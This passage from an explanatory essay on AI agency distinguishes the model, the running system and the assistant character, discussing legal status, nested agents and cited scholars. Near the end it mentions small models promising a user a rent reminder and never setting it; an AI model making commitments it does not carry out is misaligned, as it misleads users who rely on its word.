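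Their argument works better for legal status. Fourie separates legal from moral agency. A company, he notes, can make contracts and appear in court in its own name, while young children have legal rights but generally can't make binding contracts. Legislators could give an AI system a similar status without deciding whether it has beliefs or desires. That would settle who must pay for the damage, but not what kind of system caused it.

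### The model, the running system or the character?

Someone who asks whether a language model is an agent could mean any of three things:

- *The model* is the set of numerical weights that developers produced in training.
- *The running system* is the model together with the software, tools, memory and instructions for a particular task.
- *The character* is the assistant that users meet in the text, with its name, manner and apparent opinions.

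Suppose a firm uses one model to run two investment agents, telling one to maximise profits and the other to minimise carbon emissions. If the model were the agent, it would be pursuing conflicting goals with no way to detect the conflict, because nothing connects the two tasks. Each running system, however, has one goal and one record of what it has done. This distinction also helps with Ward's question about personhood, whether every copy of a model's weights would be a separate individual. For agency, it is simpler to count running systems than copies, because a single copy can serve thousands of tasks, each with its own goal. Foster also treats the running system as the agent.

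The running system has less definite boundaries than an animal. Barandiaran and Almendros find it hard to say whether the system in a language model is the text passing through, the operations that transform the text, or the hardware, which works the same way whatever it is computing. Engineers can also replace parts of the system. When GPT-5.1 took over GPT-4o-mini's trades, the goal and the record stayed the same, as they would if a firm replaced one of its traders. But what the system did next depended on which model had taken over, so anyone who wants to predict its behaviour should probably treat it as a new agent.

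An agent can also contain other agents. Franklin and Graesser describe Sumpy, a program that maintained a computer's files. One part moved through the folders, others compressed or backed up what they found, and another put the program to sleep when the computer was busy. Each part met their definition, so Sumpy was both one agent and several. Many current systems are similar, with one language-model agent assigning work to others. Osmond and Jego say that the European Data Protection Supervisor reserves the term "agentic AI" for these systems, and reply that a single system with tools already qualifies. The whole system and its parts can all be agents, just as a company and its employees can.

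The character is the weakest candidate. Barandiaran and Almendros compare it to a phantom that the user helps to create by treating the text as one side of a conversation. Similarly, Sherlock Holmes solves crimes only in stories, which Conan Doyle wrote. The comparison isn't exact, because software carries out some of what the assistant writes, such as a command to delete a file. But the character can also make a promise that the running system does nothing to keep, as when small models promised to remind a user about the rent and never set the reminder.
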